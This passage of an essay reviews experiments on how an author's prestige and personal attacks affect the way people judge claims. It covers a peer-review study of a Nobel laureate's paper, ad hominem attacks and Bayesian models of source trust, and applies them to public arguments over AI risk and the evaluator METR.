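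One remedy is to let outsiders run the tests, but this starts an argument about the outsiders. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026), from the conservative group Foundation for Freedom Online, attacked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, and that METR was Anthropic's favourite evaluator. It took these as signs that a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts was forming.

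The chief executive's opinion about borders has no obvious effect on a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Anthropic's preference for METR is a better reason for concern, but it suggests the opposite bias from the one the group had in mind. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to report that the company's models are safe, so any resulting bias would lead METR to understate the danger of AI.

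## Experiments on prestige and personal attack

Campaigners who list a signatory's prizes and critics who list a researcher's funders both assume that these facts change what an audience believes. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption in experiments, mostly on topics unrelated to AI.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes a peer-review experiment that used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and his work has about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career colleague at the same university, had 42 when they wrote the paper. They submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, whose editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. The editor showed some reviewers only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name.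 Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not identify who wrote it by searching for the title.

Smith's name made people more willing to review the paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. This could distort the results, because people who volunteer to review a Nobel laureate's work may differ from other reviewers. For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues therefore used only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had named nobody. These reviewers saw an author's name only if it was on the manuscript.

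| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or only minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher for new information, for how well the data supported its conclusions, and even for its figures and tables. Experienced reviewers were as susceptible as the others. The reviewers could not have been trying to win Smith's favour, because he would never learn who had written which report.

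In 1968, Merton described a common departure from the norm of universalism he had set out in 1942. He wrote that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for work of similar quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. (*Pandora's Box*, a column that discusses the experiment, also credits the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman with the term.) The experiment shows both halves of the effect. Compared with the rejection rate among reviewers who saw no name, Smith's fame lowered the rate by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's obscurity raised it by about 17.

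Such differences grow when a paper has to satisfy several people. Suppose an editor asks two reviewers to judge a paper separately and proceeds only if neither recommends rejection. At the rates in the table, the same paper would have a 60% chance of getting through under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. At this journal, 93% of papers that got through the first round with a request for revisions were eventually published. Publication brings the author citations, which add to the prestige of the author's name on the next paper.

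Someone who knows only a paper's title has good reason to expect a better paper if a famous author such as Smith wrote it. But these reviewers had the whole manuscript and the training to assess it, so the name should have added little to what they could learn from the argument itself. They still had to trust the authors on some points, such as whether they had reported every analysis they tried. That might justify a small effect, but it is hard to see how it could justify one this large.

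A reviewer who is swayed by Smith's name is also less useful to the editor, because the review partly repeats what the editor already knew. The editor knows who wrote the paper and wants a separate opinion of what is in it.

The experiment used one paper at one finance journal, and the reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was testing. The experiment can't show which reviewers judged the paper correctly, because there was no independent measure of its quality. The penalty for obscurity is also less certain than the reward for fame. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were more lenient, and their rejection rate was no longer clearly higher than the rate for the anonymized paper.

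A study of computer science, the field to which most AI research belongs, supports the same conclusion. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading conferences, some of which hide the authors' names from reviewers. Newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see names, after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because conferences that hide names may also differ in other ways, such as how hard they try to attract new people.

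If a name can influence specialists with a whole paper to judge, it probably also influences people who read a one-sentence statement about AI with Hinton's name at the top. Those readers are making less of a mistake than the reviewers did, since the statement gives them nothing else to judge. But the experiment tested a laureate in his own field, so it doesn't show whether Ben Bernanke's prize for research on banks would make readers think better of a book about superintelligence.

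### Attacks on evidence, motives and competence

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of attacking a scientist. They asked 439 American college students to rate claims such as one by Dr. Martinez of the University of Oklahoma that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure so that nobody would already have a firm opinion about them. Each student rated six claims without criticism and six that each came with a different kind of one-sentence attack. A second experiment repeated the test with 199 adults from 39 states.

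People were told to judge each claim rather than the scientist, and they rated it from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Barnes and colleagues then calculated how far each attack moved the ratings from the average for the same claim without an attack.

| Attack on Dr. Martinez | Drop in support, students | Drop in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study of the powder had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
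| He fabricated data in that study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His doctorate is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Many researchers in his field consider him sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks all lowered support for the claim, by roughly 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations, and the differences among them were not statistically reliable. The attacks on his university and his sloppiness had no reliable effect in either group. Mentioning a consultant's fee did about as much harm as pointing out that the study could not support its conclusion. This contradicted Barnes and colleagues' prediction that criticism of the evidence would do more damage than a purely personal attack.

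This is more reasonable than it sounds, because people had only Dr. Martinez's word for the claim. Learning that his study lacked a control group leaves them with almost no evidence for the claim, and so does learning that he was a paid consultant, if they think such a consultant would praise the powder whatever he had found. Either attack should therefore return them to what they believed before he spoke.

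It is impossible to tell from these figures whether people went further than that and took the fee as a sign that the powder did not prevent cancer. Barnes and colleagues measured opinion after the scientist's claim and after the attack, but had no group that considered the claim without a scientist behind it. For one of the twelve claims, they give the average rating without an attack, which was 3.03. A shift of 0.6 against the claim would take it to about 3.6, close to the scale's midpoint of 3.5. That would fit people going back to having no opinion, but it is only one claim.

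It is harder to justify how little the attacks on competence affected people, since a sloppy scientist is also unreliable. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people base trust on a speaker's ability, goodwill and integrity, and that doubts about ability damage trust less than doubts about goodwill or integrity. The wording may also have mattered, because every version mentioned Dr. Martinez's title and university post, which may have reassured people more than gossip about his carelessness worried them. The result therefore doesn't show that readers ignore Yudkowsky's lack of a degree.

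Scientists may react differently from the public. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods much more important to credibility than the source of funding. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. But the difference fits Hardwig's view that a speaker's motives matter more to outsiders, who can't check the work.

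The charge of bias is the most common personal attack in the dispute over AI. If the foot-powder result carries over, telling an audience that a speaker has money at stake could weaken a claim about as much as finding an error in it, with far less work. This would help Sacks against Anthropic as much as it would help people who point out that Andreessen invests in AI companies. An effective accusation can also support a false claim. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say that conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

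The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a real argument. Nobody defended Dr. Martinez against the attack, and he gave no reasoning that readers could check. The experiment also didn't test simple abuse, charges of inconsistency or guilt by association, so we can infer little from it about the effect of calling a group a cult.

### Whether people follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a speaker's identity ought to matter. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, applied it to an extreme personal attack, the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler supported it. The strength of this argument depends on how much more likely Hitler was to adopt a bad policy than a good one. His support therefore gives a listener some reason to suspect an unfamiliar policy, but almost none to suspect road building, which nearly every government supports.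 In three experiments, people's judgements of the argument were sensitive to the probabilities in Bayes' rule.

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, modelled the argument that a claim is true because an expert says so. Their model combines the expert's knowledge and honesty, since an expert can lack either. In two experiments, people rated how convincing the claim was, and their ratings were "broadly consistent" with the model.

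In *Trump supported it?!*, Madsen (2016) used a similar model in a test with real politicians. In the summer of 2015, he asked 252 American voters to rate five presidential candidates for trustworthiness and political expertise. Donald Trump scored lowest on both, averaging about 18 and 20 out of 100, though most of the voters were Democrats. The voters also estimated how likely different kinds of politician would be to support a good policy and a bad one. On average, they gave a trustworthy expert an 80% chance of supporting a good policy and a 23% chance of supporting a bad one. For a politician who was neither trustworthy nor expert, the figures were 18% and 71%.

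If the ratings are treated as probabilities and used to weight these estimates, Trump would support a policy with probability 0.289 if it was good and 0.634 if it was bad. The voters then read a dialogue about an unnamed policy, in which one person had no idea whether it was good and the other said that Trump had publicly supported it. Starting from 50%, Bayes' rule gives this probability that the policy is good:

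0.289 / (0.289 + 0.634) ≈ 0.31

The voters' actual answers averaged 31%. When the dialogue said that Trump had attacked the policy, the same calculation gives 66%, and their answers averaged 64%.

Madsen made a separate prediction for each voter and did not adjust the model afterwards to improve the fit. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in the average answers across the five candidates. For individual voters, it accounted for 46% of the variation when a candidate supported the policy and 32% when a candidate attacked it. Some voters had misunderstood the questions about probability, and others probably cared about things the model leaves out, such as a candidate's sex or family.

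A good fit shows that people's conclusions agreed with their opinions of the speaker, but not that those opinions were accurate. These voters treated Trump like the corrupt inspector, whose approval is a reason to think a dam unsafe. An opponent's support can be a reason to doubt a policy, because people who want different things from a government will often call different policies good. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a factual claim such as the extinction-risk claim, whose truth does not depend on what the speaker values.

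People also depart from Bayes' rule in ways that would matter for AI. Madsen told 511 other voters about two candidates in turn, Jeb Bush and Bernie Sanders. The order should make no difference under the rule, but when both men supported the policy, the average answer differed by about 12 points depending on which of them came last. Someone who hears Hinton's warning and then LeCun's reassurance might likewise end up with a different belief from someone who hears them in the reverse order.

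Other experiments have found that people can notice that two sources depend on each other and still mostly fail to give them less weight. Readers may therefore give too much weight to a long list of signatories who influenced one another. People also trust a speaker less after hearing an unexpected claim, so a listener who finds extinction absurd may lower his opinion of Hinton instead of raising his estimate of the risk. This can be reasonable, because a surprising claim is some evidence that the speaker is unreliable. It also means that two people with very different views of the risk can hear the same warning and remain just as far apart.

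More encouragingly, *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* found that people in everyday arguments are "extremely sensitive" to whether a personal attack gives them relevant evidence. It suggests that they are unlikely to be able to switch this sensitivity off in a more formal setting such as a courtroom. If so, asking the public to ignore who is speaking about AI would probably fail. Telling people which facts about a speaker are relevant might be more useful.

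### Experiments with warnings about AI

Few experiments seem to have changed only the person who delivers a warning about AI, or to have tested the effect of labels such as "doomer".

The survey at the Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book measured how opinions changed after a warning, but did not test whether the speaker's identity affected the change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and a discussion. Their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it.

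That is roughly what one would expect if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and experts had already taken them into account, or if newcomers deferred to confident speakers and experts did not. The figures can't separate the two explanations because everyone heard the same speakers. The survey also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares, who co-wrote the book, is one of its two authors.

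Some recent experiments test what happens when people learn about an AI persuader's motives. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions. Some had first read a general warning, and in one study another group also read about the chatbot's specific motives. The warning gave some protection. People might respond in the same way to a warning about Altman's or LeCun's motives, but they may suspect a chatbot more readily than a person with a long career.

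The closest evidence on insults comes from arguments with people who deny scientific findings. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* describes research in which people read a science denier's message, either alone or with a rebuttal in neutral or hostile language. Without a rebuttal, the message lowered readers' support for what it attacked by about half a standard deviation. Readers noticed the rudeness of the hostile rebuttals, but it made very little difference to how well they worked.

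This evidence suggests that the rudeness of calling someone a "doomer" would not by itself change many minds about AI. But the word also suggests that the person would expect disaster whatever the facts were, which makes it more like the accusation about Dr. Martinez's fee than like simple rudeness. The label could therefore do more damage than ordinary hostility, though experiments on foot powder and science denial are no basis for estimating how much more.

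Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose obscure claims and unknown scientists, but many people already have opinions about AI and about Musk or Altman. An attack may have less effect on people who have made up their minds, or it may only give them another reason to believe what they already did. The response to Coxon also showed that prestige isn't the only factor.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give people the same short warning and attribute it at random to a prize-winning scientist, a chief executive, a former employee, an actor or nobody. They would need to ask people to estimate the risk beforehand, which would show whether an unpopular speaker leaves those estimates unchanged or lowers them. They could also attribute a reassurance to each of these speakers, to see whether audiences treat the two sides alike. Half of the participants could also receive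 an argument they could check. If they weighed it, the speaker's name should matter less to them than to the other half.
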